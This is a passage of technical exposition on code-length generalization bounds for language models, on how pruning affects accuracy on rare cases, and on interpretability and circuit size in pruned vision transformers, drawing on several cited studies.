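The number k is a code length, not a count of weights. Suppose pruning removes 90% of a network's one million 16-bit weights. Storing the remaining weights takes 1.6 million bits, and recording which ones remain takes about 470,000 more, for a total of about 2.07 million. Keeping every weight but rounding each to two bits takes 2 million. The two networks are about equally simple by this measure, although one has ten times as many weights.

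We also have to choose the code before seeing the examples. Otherwise we could give a one-bit description to a network that had memorised all million examples, and the formula would bound its test error at 0.14%.

The guarantee depends only on there being few short descriptions, as Kelly pointed out about such theorems. Like Akaike's estimate, it covers only new data from the same source. It is only an upper limit, so a model with a long description may still predict well.

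### Current bounds for language models

A generalization bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. These bounds treated each document as one example, which required compressing the models so severely that they generated ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token as a separate example, which raised the number of examples to 1.2 trillion on one dataset. Their bound guarantees that LLaMA-2-7B, with its weights rounded to two bits, is wrong about the next token at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. But the guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts in the dataset, not new contexts.

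LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger, had a weaker guarantee, at 58.3%, even though it fits the text better. The formula adds about 6 percentage points to the training error for 14 billion bits and about 20 for 140 billion. The smaller model's stronger guarantee does not mean that it predicts better.

In practice, larger models are trained on more data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. If the number of bits per weight is also fixed, k/n, the model's size in bits divided by the number of training tokens, stays the same as models grow. The generalization bounds still improved with size, because the loss varied less from token to token and rounding the weights did less harm.

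Finzi and colleagues also estimated code length without counting weights. In this method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each piece of data in a code based on the current network, and both then train on that piece. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the data with the final network, gives an estimate of how much information the network absorbed. For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, which suggests that larger models store less information per weight. The method gave worse bounds than counting rounded weights at the sizes tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to give better ones starting at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

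Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of difference for 639 image classifiers in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* and found that it correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. This is weaker evidence for compression than it seems, because the sender always encodes data that the network has not yet trained on. The measure therefore resembles an average of the network's errors on new data during training, and we would expect it to follow test error whether or not short codes explain good predictions.

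The tightest recent bounds concern small changes to existing models. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted language models that judge whether other models' answers are safe. They froze the original weights and trained only an adaptor, a small set of added parameters. For a model with eight billion weights and 32 layers, the shortest adaptor has one two-bit number per layer and a shared 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. The original weights add nothing to k because they were fixed before the researchers drew the examples.

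On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the shortest kind of adaptor had a guaranteed error rate of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model. Ordinary adaptors were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long, so their bounds were vacuous, but their error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower. The short adaptor is therefore the better choice for a judge only when a guarantee matters more than accuracy.

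### Sparsity and test error

Measured test error does not change steadily as more of a network is pruned. Zhang's image classifier was originally 83.7% accurate, and 81.6% accurate after finetuning without pruning. The table gives its accuracy after pruning and the same finetuning.

| Weights removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
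| Magnitude | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 76.6% | 55.2% |

Accuracy is highest at 30%, but by too little to matter. Overall, it stays nearly flat and then falls steeply, so removing half the weights neither helped nor hurt predictions.

When many training labels are wrong, pruning can produce a pattern called sparse double descent. Moderate pruning increases test error, heavier pruning reduces it because the network can no longer store the wrong labels, and still heavier pruning increases it again because it removes parts the network needs.

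The best degree of compression also depends on the amount of data. When Lamb and colleagues compared adaptors stored with different precision, two bits per number gave the best average guarantees on their two smaller datasets, while four bits did better on the two larger ones. With more examples, each extra bit adds less to the bound, and rounding errors matter more.

### Damage to rare cases

Average accuracy can hide a large loss of accuracy on a few inputs. If accuracy on 1% of inputs falls from 90% to 50% and nothing else changes, the average falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Code-length bounds can hide the same loss, because they limit the average error and not the error on any particular kind of input.

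Zhang cites earlier findings that pruning harms some classes and atypical examples much more than others, and also found large differences between classes. Removing 70% of the weights without recovery training reduced accuracy on pictures of American alligators from 92% to 48%. Magnitude pruning and Wanda damaged mostly the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 90% removal. Each class had only 50 test images, so the result for a single class is noisy. But when Zhang split the images into halves, the classes that lost the most accuracy were largely the same in both.

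Compression can also erase memorised facts. Lotfi and colleagues trained small language models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As the researchers reduced the precision of the weights, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the formula-generated ones. A formula applies to many sequences and can survive some damage, but a model has to store each random sequence separately.

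A compressed network can therefore be a good guide to the original's usual behaviour but a poor guide to the exceptions, which may be what safety researchers care about most.

### Whether pruned networks are easier to read

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret by removing unnecessary weights, harder by forcing the remaining weights to serve several functions, or neither. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, 20% at a time, and after each round reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. They measured interpretability by counting the units whose active regions overlapped sufficiently with the parts of pictures that people had labelled with one concept, such as an object or a texture.

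The number of interpretable units hardly changed until fewer than 17% of the weights remained, when accuracy also began to fall. Individual units were less stable. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Only a little over half of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their meaning, so a researcher who labelled the pruned network's units could not simply transfer the labels to the original network.

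*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) likewise found almost no correlation (0.09) between the share of weights removed and an automated interpretability score. Even networks with an accuracy of 0.1% could score well. For example, a network that mostly distinguishes colours may have units whose responses are easy to predict, even though its classifications are nearly random.

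### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

Zhang tested decisions more directly by comparing circuits. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which processes patches of a picture instead of words. For each of 100 classes, such as alligators, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether a picture belongs to that class. The model has 74,160 nodes, each of which is a neuron, a part of an attention head or a single number at one of several other points in a layer.

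In this comparison, Zhang guarded against the problems Drori had found in circuits from sparse language models. The circuits had to match the model's decisions, not the correct labels, and layer normalisation could not amplify the few signals that remained. Zhang also trimmed all the circuits for a class to the same level of agreement with their models, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

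The weights became more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Zhang measured this against networks with the same weights in random positions.

| | Original | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Share of all nodes in an average circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
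| Share of the remaining weights in an average circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned models in the table used Wanda and finetuning on labels. Across all four models pruned with Wanda, including two recovered by distillation, circuits were larger than the original model's by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. The share of their circuits that different classes had in common stayed about the same or rose slightly.

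The same circuits have about a third as many weights after pruning removes 70% of the network's weights, and about a ninth as many after it removes 90%. But pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits contain at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. A researcher would conclude from the weight count that the decisions had become much simpler, but from the node count that they had become slightly more complicated.

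### The finetuned control and the restoration test

Finetuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned the original without removing any weights. Its circuits grew by 0.24 points. The circuits of the model with 70% of its weights removed grew by 0.58 points more than that, so pruning accounts for most of their growth.

Zhang scored how well the neurons that mattered most for a class distinguished it from other classes, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The original model scored 0.853, the model that was only finetuned scored 0.773, and the model that was pruned and finetuned scored 0.791. Finetuning therefore caused the loss, and pruning slightly reduced it. Without the finetuned-only model as a control, the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would have looked like damage from pruning.

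To test whether the circuits contain what the decisions depend on, Zhang removed 70% of the weights without recovery training, then restored some of those that had connected nodes in one class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the drop in the probability that the model gave to the correct class after Wanda pruning, and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%. Restoring weights in the alligator circuit brought accuracy on alligators back up from 48% to 92%.

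This test gives stronger evidence than a circuit's performance in isolation, because the rest of the pruned network keeps running. The evidence supports only the original model's circuits, since Zhang did not test the pruned models' circuits this way.

The circuits Zhang found are not minimal. When Zhang doubled the penalty for each node during the search, the circuits matched the original model equally well with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes. Differences in circuit size between models are more reliable than the absolute sizes. No alternative setting clearly produced smaller circuits after pruning, although the increase disappeared in some of them. For instance, when Zhang replaced deleted activations with values from other pictures instead of averages, the distilled model with 90% of its weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits.

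### Why networks trained to be sparse may differ

Gao and colleagues found that circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections in language models trained with few nonzero weights as in dense ones. This result differs from Zhang's partly because Gao's team counted connections, and by that count Zhang's pruned circuits are also much smaller than the original network's. It would be fairer to compare the number of nodes at matched fidelity in Zhang's pruned networks and Gao's sparse ones.

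The method of finding circuits may also contribute. Gao and colleagues selected circuits for their performance on a task, without requiring them to match the model's own decisions. When Zhang selected circuits by labels in a similar way, the circuits could learn a false rule that assigned pictures of an unrelated class to the target class. These circuits were right 92.9% of the time on new pictures, using only 19% of the original model's nodes. Small circuits found this way may therefore be partly a product of the search, as Drori's results also suggest.

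Zhang proposes a more fundamental explanation. A network trained with few connections has to learn a computation that works with them. Pruning starts from a computation learned with all the connections and removes weights without regard to which class they help predict. The pruned network may then perform the same entangled computation less accurately. Recovery training rewards correct answers or agreement with the original network, so it does not train the network to concentrate each decision in fewer nodes.

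The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues also kept far fewer weights, one in a thousand. Zhang's kept at least one in ten, and at one in ten they had already lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy. Pruning a finished network may damage it too much before it is sparse enough for its circuits to become simple. The tasks differ too, and recognising an alligator probably takes more computation than choosing a quotation mark.

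Smaller circuits may not require training from scratch. Yan and colleagues found them by factorising the weights of an ordinary trained language model into sparse matrices, which creates new units. Pruning only removes connections and keeps the old units, so those units may be part of the problem. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the beginning. If its circuits had fewer nodes under the same safeguards, neither the task nor the counting method could explain the difference.
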